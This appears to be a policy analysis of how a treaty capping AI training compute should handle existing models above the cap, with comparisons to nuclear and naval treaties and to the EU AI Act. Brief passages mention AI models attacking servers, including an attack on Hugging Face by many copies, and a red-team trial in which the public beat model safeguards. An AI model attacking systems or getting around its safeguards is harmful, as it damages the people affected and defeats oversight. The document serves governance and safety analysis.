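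The freeze also left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States. The US Senate responded by asking the president to seek equal limits in any future treaty. American bombers and warheads made up for part of the difference, but the unequal totals were still hard to defend at home. Any agreement that accepts whatever each country has on the cut-off date could face the same problem.

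Large cuts in long-range weapons came only with START I, signed 19 years after SALT I. The INF Treaty eliminated land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres without an earlier freeze on them. Better relations between Washington and Moscow in the late 1980s probably mattered more than the freezes. An exemption might therefore be a first step towards withdrawing the most dangerous models, but negotiators should not assume that withdrawal will follow automatically.

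Treaties that cut existing weapons show that a leading power will sometimes give up more than its rival. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors could count the missiles and visit the sites, and START I led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. Each country also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. A rollback at 10^24 FLOP would leave both countries with little in reserve, so it would require a greater sacrifice than either treaty did.

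The Washington treaty limited total tonnage and listed by name the ships each navy had to scrap. The United States included its own ships in its proposal, which made the proposal much harder to dismiss as a trick. The treaty stopped the race to build battleships for over a decade, though the navies kept competing in cruisers, whose numbers it did not limit.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington treaty and START I as precedents for setting a cap below the current maximum. But those treaties also removed weapons that exceeded the new limits, while the MIRI draft would not remove any models. The treaties show that governments can agree to a limit lower than what they already have, but not that such a limit works when everything above it stays in use. They are at least as useful to someone arguing for a rollback.

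### Unequal rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons because they had tested them before 1967. Every other country that joined promised never to acquire any. In return, the five agreed to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear energy and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

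The National Academies' history calls the treaty inherently discriminatory. At the review conferences of 1975 and 1980, important countries without nuclear weapons strongly criticised the United States and the Soviet Union for making too little progress on a complete test ban. Many of them saw continued testing as a symbol of the unequal treatment. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states still have nuclear weapons more than half a century after it took effect.

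Yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted. Its parties agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely, and it now has 191 of them. Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea joined but later withdrew. The unfair exemption did not prevent near-universal membership, but a treaty against superintelligence needs to do better, since a single country outside it could cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

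A compute cap would be fairer than the NPT in one important respect. The MIRI draft would stop everyone from training above the cap, including the countries that already have the largest models, whereas the NPT let the five nuclear powers go on building and testing new weapons. Other countries could also use many of the exempt models as customers, which they can't do with nuclear weapons.

However, the draft contains no promise like the NPT's commitment to disarmament. It requires a review conference every three years, but it never requires the owners of exempt models to reduce or replace them. The long disappointment over nuclear disarmament suggests that a vague promise would not keep other countries satisfied. It would be easier to hold governments to a list of models with dates for retesting or withdrawal.

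### The United States, China and other countries

An exemption would make a cap much easier for the United States to accept. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. The exemption would preserve part of that lead, because American companies could keep running the strongest hosted models after everyone had stopped training larger ones.

China would have the opposite concern, that the agreement would preserve the American lead. In 2025 Scher and colleagues guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A cap on both countries would stop China from closing the gap with larger training runs, so a lead of a few months could last for decades. In 1922 Japan accepted a smaller battleship fleet than Britain and the United States, but resentment of the unequal ratio helped turn its leaders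 against the treaty, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

Chinese negotiators could ask for a later cut-off date to give their companies time to catch up, but American companies would keep training too. The negotiators could instead ask the United States to restrict its strongest models or guarantee Chinese users access to them, either of which would be a smaller demand than a full rollback.

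A full rollback would be unequal in the other direction, putting the United States at a disadvantage. The American government could have the strongest American models switched off because they are hosted, but everyone could keep using open-weight Chinese models such as Kimi K3. It is hard to imagine an American president signing such an agreement. This is a better reason to expect a rollback to fail than the general claim that leading powers never give anything up.

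Most countries have no frontier models, so an exemption would give them nothing of their own to keep, and the cap would prevent them from ever building an equivalent. The MIRI draft offers them an incentive to join: members could own and operate advanced AI chips under supervision, while countries that refuse could not buy them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a similar bargain in which only countries that accept international oversight of AI could import the most advanced chips.

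These countries would have little say in how the agreement worked. The United States and China, acting as the Executive Council, could amend it without anyone else's consent. Other members could recommend changes, but the council could ignore them. Scher and colleagues expect countries with substantial economic and military resources to join only if the agreement suits their interests, and they leave open who else might get a seat on the council.

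A rollback would do little to reduce this inequality. The same two governments would control the council, and American and Chinese companies would still have most of the expertise. A hospital in Kenya or a bank in Brazil that relied on an American model would lose it along with everyone else. The governments of countries like these might gain more from a seat on the council, or from secure access to the exempt models, than from a rollback.

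## Writing the rule for models above the cap

An agreement that caps training compute can exempt existing models above the cap without conditions, exempt them but limit how their owners modify and use them, exempt them until a fixed date, or require a rollback. Each rule reflects a different judgment about how dangerous the models are now.

| Rule | What it assumes about present danger | What it costs | How its failure would show |
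|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional exemption | No existing model is dangerous, and none will become so | Governments have no power to act if they were wrong | A model does serious harm and nobody has the authority to stop it |
| Exemption with limits | The models are tolerable now, but more training or use in AI research could change that | Inspectors have to watch the owners for as long as the cap lasts | Test scores keep rising although owners obey the limits, or inspectors miss banned research |
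| Exemption with an end date | The models are tolerable for some years, but nobody can vouch for them over decades | Users may lose models that nobody can lawfully replace | Governments extend the date repeatedly without new evidence |
| Rollback | Some models are already too dangerous, or nobody can show that they are not | With a low cap, users lose nearly all the leading models, and leading states may refuse to sign | Owners keep secret copies, or people openly run banned models |

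A drafter can combine these rules or apply different ones to different models. The MIRI draft limits how much an owner may train an existing model but sets almost no conditions on running it. Another agreement might exempt models from 2023 and restrict only the newest ones.

Someone also has to look for the signs of failure. Under an unconditional exemption, nobody has a duty to retest old models, so governments might learn that one had become dangerous only after it had done damage.

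### What a rollback can reach

A developer can switch off a hosted model for every customer at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Cloud companies that run copies for their own customers have to switch those off too. A shutdown does not prove that every copy is gone, because the weights of even a very large model fit on a handful of portable drives and inspectors cannot search everywhere in a company. But they can check whether the chips in declared facilities are running the model. A rollback clause should therefore order the owner to stop running the model and give up the known copies, and rely on chip monitoring to find hidden copies in use.

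The drafter also has to decide what happens to the copies the owner gives up. Destroying them removes the risk of theft but makes a mistaken withdrawal permanent. Sealed storage under joint guard would let researchers study the model and let governments restore it later, but the copies could still be stolen.

Nobody can do the same with an open-weight model. The MIRI draft allows anyone to keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and gpt-oss-120B runs on one, so even perfect enforcement of the draft's chip rules would not reveal a private copy.

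A rollback could still reduce how widely people use such a model. Websites could stop distributing the file, and operators of monitored data centres could refuse to run it. These measures might not stop a hobbyist from running one copy, but they would stop a company from running ten thousand. That would help because some dangers depend on many copies working together, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

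EU legislators met a similar problem when they banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, they expect a provider to act when people get around its safeguards, but only in ways that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source. A treaty could similarly require the owner of a hosted model to end all access, and the publisher of an open-weight model to remove its own files, without making the publisher liable for copies beyond its control.

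### The cut-off date and finished training

Article II of the MIRI draft deals with existing models in one sentence, which classes "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force" as post-training. The cut-off date is therefore the day the agreement takes effect, and the sentence covers anything that counts as "an AI", whether or not it is finished.

Article IV requires a government that discovers a training run above the thresholds to report and halt it, and the run can resume only if the Technical Body approves. A large run in progress on the cut-off date would presumably have to stop, but the company could then claim that the half-trained model counts as an existing one.

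The European Union's AI Act avoids this dispute by using the date of release. Article 111 gives providers extra time to comply for general-purpose models "placed on the market before 2 August 2025", which the European Commission explains as made available for the first time. Outsiders can usually find out when a model was released, but only its developer knows exactly when training ended.

A release date would also suit a treaty with a cut-off that has already passed, which negotiators might choose to discourage a rush to beat the deadline. A public release leaves a record that can show a model existed before the cut-off. Registering a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights file, would prove only that the file existed on the day of registration.

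Release has a weakness of its own, because a company could publish an untested model the day before the deadline. Requiring a period of outside use would prevent this:

> An existing model is one that its owner made available to outside users at least six months before the cut-off date and has entered in the inventory.

Under this wording, a model does not qualify if it is unfinished, was released in the last six months, or is kept by a company for internal use, like the unreleased models that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026. The clause would act as a rollback for all of these models. That is a real drawback, but they are also the models with the least evidence of safety. The agreement could let their owners keep the weights in secure storage for safety research.

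The cutoff for an exemption should be a fixed calendar date. Article 111 originally exempted high-risk systems, such as some hiring systems, if they were on the market before 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment replaced that date with the date the high-risk rules begin to apply and also postponed those rules, so more systems will qualify. The MIRI draft similarly uses "entered into force" as its cutoff, so if ratification took an extra year, another year's models would be exempt.

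### An inventory of existing models

The MIRI draft would require each government to give the Technical Body a register of its large chip clusters, with their location, type and serial numbers, and to update it every 90 days. The draft proposes no similar register for models, so inspectors would know where the chips were but would have no list of the models that owners may lawfully run on them.

The second stage of their plan for reaching an agreement, which comes before any binding limits, is a possible starting point. The United States and China would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering each system's purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centres, but not its weights or algorithms. Other countries would begin to disclose how many models they had above agreed thresholds. A drafter could turn these reports into a permanent inventory by adding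 each model's training compute, release date, owner and hash, and noting whether it is hosted or open-weight.

Owners might leave models they would rather not disclose off the list. The simplest remedy is to exempt only listed models, so an owner who hides one loses the right to run it. The Washington Naval Treaty named individual ships, and naming individual models would likewise leave less room for argument than a general description. The locations of hosted weights should stay confidential, because publishing them would help thieves.

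The inventory also needs a rule for modified versions. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with them. Under the bill, unmodified copies of a large model, copies combined with other software, and copies with a limited amount of fine-tuning all counted as derivatives. A copy fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, counted as a new large model.

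A treaty could borrow the idea of derivatives but not the number, because it is 30 times MIRI's cap for a completely new model. If every derivative shares its parent's entry, an order to suspend the parent also covers the products that other companies have built around it. Without this rule, an owner could slightly alter a copy, rename it and claim that the order did not apply.

Timing also matters for modified versions. The law firm Simmons & Simmons concludes in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* that the transition rule helps both a general-purpose model and a modified version of it if both were on the European market before 2 August 2025. A version modified after the cut-off date is a harder case, and a treaty should settle it in the text.

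### Limits on further training

The drafter would have to change MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP per post-training run into a limit on a model's cumulative post-training compute, and decide whether to set it as a fixed amount or as a share of the model's original training compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning made a statistically significant difference to a language model's performance, about 2 percent, once it reached 14.4 percent of the original training compute. For laws that impose duties such as reporting, they therefore suggest counting fine-tuning towards the legal threshold once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute.

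That share would be far too generous to the largest models if it were used as a limit under a cap. The owner of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP could add 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 45 times what anyone may use to train a new model, while the owner of a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP could add only 6 × 10^23. A fixed amount is better because it does not grow with the compute used to train the original model.

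Another option is to let owners keep a model only as long as they do not change it much. *Article 111* does this for high-risk systems, which stay exempt unless they undergo "significant changes in their designs". This wording covers changes that use little compute, but nobody can say in advance which changes are significant. An owner who fears losing the exemption may also put off useful repairs, as some owners of old power plants seem to have done. A treaty could set a FLOP limit for ordinary training and require owners to report any change that raises a model's test scores by more than a set amount.

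Limits on an exempt model do not cover new models that learn from its outputs. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an old model in this way can cut the compute needed for a new one by a factor of up to about ten, and they recommend taking this reduction into account. If an exempt model wrote a substantial part of a new model's training data, a treaty could count the new model's training compute as ten times the actual amount. A developer could then use at most 10^23 FLOP, the same as the limit for post-training an existing model.

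One published proposal uses a much stricter method that counts every computation in a model's history. The total would include the compute used to train the base model before fine-tuning, any models that wrote training data, the models that helped make those, and so on. Training runs above a lower threshold would need oversight, and anything above a higher one would be forbidden unless every government in the agreement and a large majority of an expert board approved it.

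For a model already above the higher threshold, even a tiny amount of fine-tuning would be forbidden by default, because the total includes all the compute from its original training. The proposal's higher threshold also forbids "execution" of a large computation, not just training. If running a model counts as execution, and its training belongs to the history of that computation, the rule would require a rollback. A drafter who wanted to use this method but keep existing models in service would have to state that inference is exempt.

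Tracing every input would be impossible without some stopping point, since much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models. Under the proposal's safe harbour, a developer need not trace anything further if the run starts only from random numbers and from data that provably existed before September 2021. That date comes before ChatGPT and the large amount of machine-written text that followed it. But a model trained only on such data would have no information about later events. A treaty could move the safe harbour to its own cut-off date, but this would also exempt everything that AI models had written by then from tracing.

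A clause that combines a fixed total with a rule for derivatives might read:

> The owner of an exempt model, and anyone who modifies a copy of it, shall keep the total compute used to train that copy and its predecessors since the cut-off date below 10^23 FLOP.

The Technical Body could approve training above the limit of 10^23 operations for repairs and updates. Inspectors could enforce the limit against companies that train in declared facilities, but someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on a few chips at home would probably escape notice. A private owner with sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about ten weeks to reach the limit.

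### Use in AI research

Using an exempt model for banned research would already break the agreement, but the draft is less clear about the company that supplied the model. Article VIII forbids governments to assist such research, including by "providing controlled tools or chips", but Article II does not define controlled tools. If an added sentence defined the term to include exempt models, governments would have to stop companies from selling access to anyone who used these models for banned research, which could give every owner a reason to check its customers.

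Article I might also apply. Governments promise there not to "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI", or artificial superintelligence. That probably covers some uses of the best models of late 2026 by the companies that built them. A broad promise is a poor guide for an engineer who wants to know whether a particular request is legal, however, so the drafter should add a specific rule:

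> The owner of an exempt model shall not use it for Banned Research or knowingly let others do so, and shall keep records that let inspectors check compliance.

Banning all use in AI research would be simpler to enforce but would also stop safety research, which the halt is mainly meant to make time for. The drafter could allow safety projects that the Technical Body has approved in advance, but companies would then have a reason to describe capabilities work as safety work, and some projects are both. The draft already provides for auditors from the United States and China inside high-risk organisations. They could read the records and question the researchers there, but could not do this with private users of open-weight models.

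### Who may order a suspension

The MIRI draft lets the Technical Body pause a training run but gives nobody explicit power to stop a finished model. In an emergency, the Director-General, who heads the Technical Body, could immediately make 30-day changes to the FLOP thresholds, the cluster size that governments must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research. A lower FLOP threshold would stop more training runs but would not affect a model that had already been trained.

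Governments might be able to stop a model indirectly. Article I forbids them to deploy superintelligence, but the draft defines that as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so the ban would apply much too late. Article VII requires owners to power off their chips if inspectors cannot tell whether the chips are being used for prohibited activities. That could shut down an exempt model, along with everything else running on the same chips.

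The EU has a more direct power. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict access to a general-purpose model, or "withdraw or recall the model". The wording does not limit this to new models. The process is slower than a treaty would need, because the Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make those promises binding and close the case. That is reasonable when a company has time to fix a problem, but if a model is attacking other companies' servers, the order needs to come within hours.

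The Director-General's emergency power could be extended to cover this:

> The Director-General may order the owner of an exempt model to stop running it for up to 30 days if continued use poses a security risk.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 after 19 days, so 30 days may be long enough for a problem that a new safeguard can fix. The voting rule matters more for serious problems. Under the draft, an emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and each member has a veto. The United States could therefore put a dangerous American model back into service by vetoing the change. If the change instead stayed in force until both governments agreed to end it, China could keep the best American model switched off indefinitely, so the American government would probably not sign.

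A compromise would let the Director-General renew the order, perhaps up to five times, if independent evaluators presented new evidence each time. The Council would have six months to reach an agreement, and if it failed, the model would return to service. Each government could still protect its own companies in the end. No wording can fully prevent that in an agreement between two powers that both insist on a veto, but the evidence would at least be on record.

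### Review and end dates

The MIRI draft sets no end date for its exemption of existing models. The United States and China would both have to agree to an amendment adding one, so either country could keep the exemption in place indefinitely. If the draft included an end date, the exemption would lapse unless both countries agreed to renew it.

Reviewers would also need up-to-date test results, which the draft does not guarantee. Under Article XIII, the Technical Body may test models that developers create through declared training or post-training. An owner who never trained an existing model further, or used less than 10^22 FLOP each time, would have nothing to declare and could avoid the tests. Scher and colleagues recognise that new prompting methods might greatly improve an old AI's performance and want the Technical Body to track such gains. To do so, it would need the right to test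 every model in the inventory.

The European rule for general-purpose models has a gentler end date. Providers of models released before August 2025 must "take the necessary steps in order to comply" with the Act by 2 August 2027. The 2026 amendment kept that deadline and added a much shorter one for systems that generate images, sound, video or text. Providers of such systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the duty to mark their output as artificial.

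These deadlines work because a provider can carry out the duties for an old model, for example by writing documentation or adding a label. But an owner cannot reduce the compute already used to train a model. A compute-cap treaty that copied the European wording would therefore require a rollback on the day the transition ended. To avoid this, the drafter has to specify what an old model must do to stay in use, such as pass certain tests or meet a security standard.

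Finke compares possible conditions for relaxing a compute cap, and many of the same considerations apply to ending an exemption. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it is a poor measure of whether the danger has passed. Finke also warns that companies would concentrate their lobbying on the expiry date. Conditions based on progress in safety are a better measure of the danger but are harder to check.

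The rule could also require a record without serious incidents. Finke considers such a record weak evidence, and points out that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose. An exemption would also tempt competitors to provoke a rival's model into bad behaviour in the hope of getting it withdrawn, and owners would have a reason to hide incidents. Inspectors should therefore investigate the cause of an incident before counting it against a model.

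Tests can mislead reviewers as well. Finke describes a trial where outside testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful content, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A review that relied on a small team of official testers could renew permission to use a model whose safeguards would fail in wider use.

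Governments do not have to settle the tests before they sign. Finke recommends a five-year agreement and a new organisation that would spend those years working out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties still could not agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. An exemption could follow the same timetable:

> Each exemption ends five years after the cut-off date. The Executive Council may renew it for two years at a time if the model has passed the Technical Body's current tests within the past year.

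This rule adapts Finke's proposal, which assumes that people can keep using today's models without restriction while the cap is in force. If negotiations failed under Finke's version, companies would eventually be free to train larger models. Under this rule, users would lose access to models, so the owners would have a strong reason to cooperate with the people writing the tests, but also to press for easy tests.

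The treaty can list events that trigger an early review, such as a large rise in a model's test scores, the theft of its weights or a serious incident. Without such a list, an owner could insist on waiting for the next scheduled date even if a government wanted an earlier review.

### A statement that exemption is no finding of safety

An owner could treat a listing in the inventory as official approval and cite it in an advertisement, in court after an accident, or in later talks about raising the cap. The MIRI draft contains nothing to prevent this.

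The treaty also describes large models inconsistently. Under Article XV, a country that leaves the agreement must show that it will be unable to deploy "dangerous AI systems, including ASI or systems above the Agreement thresholds". A model that is exempt while its country is a member would therefore count as dangerous if the country left. This may be justified, because inspectors could no longer check what a former member did with the model. But a model's owner and its critics could each cite the treaty in their favor.

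The drafter can remove the ambiguity in two sentences:

> A model's listing in the inventory shows only that it existed before the cut-off date. The listing is not a finding that the model is safe, and it does not limit any power to suspend or withdraw the model.

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach. Its transition rule for high-risk systems applies "without prejudice to the application of Article 5", which bans certain practices. A company therefore cannot defend a banned practice by arguing that its system is old. A treaty could likewise state that no exemption overrides the ban on deploying superintelligence.

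### Three models under the four rules

Suppose an agreement with a cap of 10^24 FLOP takes effect when three models exist. The first is a hosted model that a company trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and has offered to customers for a year. The second is an open-weight model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The third is still in training and has used 6 × 10^25 of a planned 10^26 FLOP. The table uses the wording suggested above for the exemption with limits and the exemption with an end date. For the unconditional exemption, it uses only the general cap.

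| Rule | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Unfinished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional exemption | Stays in use, and the owner can train it further in runs of up to 10^24 FLOP | Stays in use, and anyone can train it further in runs of up to 10^24 FLOP | Qualifies if a saved copy counts as a model |
| Exemption with limits | Stays in use with 10^23 FLOP of further training, no banned research and possible suspension | Stays in use, but the limits bind only users whom inspectors can find | Does not qualify, and the owner puts the weights in secure storage |
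| Exemption with an end date | Shuts down after five years unless it passes a review | Disappears from monitored data centres after five years unless it passes a review, but private copies continue | Does not qualify |
| Rollback | Shuts down on the first day | Disappears from monitored data centres, but private copies continue | Training stops, and the owner gives up the weights |

What happens to the unfinished model depends largely on the rule's definitions. If a saved copy qualifies and successive runs are counted separately, its owner could complete the remaining 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 40 lawful runs, unless inspectors refused to approve them. The agreement would then have allowed a new frontier model after the cut-off date. If the copy does not qualify, the company loses everything it has spent on the run so far. It would therefore have reason to lobby for a later cut-off date, and its host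 government might agree.

The choice between limits and an end date for the hosted model depends on what could replace it. Suppose that hidden or unrecognised research still made training 1.5 times as efficient each year, and that all three developers started with equally good methods. A new model trained at the cap would match the open-weight model after about three and a half years, but the hosted one only after about 14 years. Customers of the hosted model would therefore lose a great deal if it failed its review after five years.

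Users of the open-weight model would lose little if they had to give it up after five years, because they could switch to an equally capable new one. But an end date would also achieve the least for this model, since private copies would keep running. The rule has the most effect on the hosted model. That model is also the most capable of the three that the public can use, and its loss would matter most.

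A rollback would leave the open-weight model as the strongest one available to anyone willing to ignore the law. Criminals could keep using it to look for flaws in software, while the companies defending that software would lose the hosted model and have only models below the cap, at least until newer ones caught up. Governments could reduce this problem by letting a few security teams keep supervised access to the hosted model, but other companies would soon ask for the same exemption.
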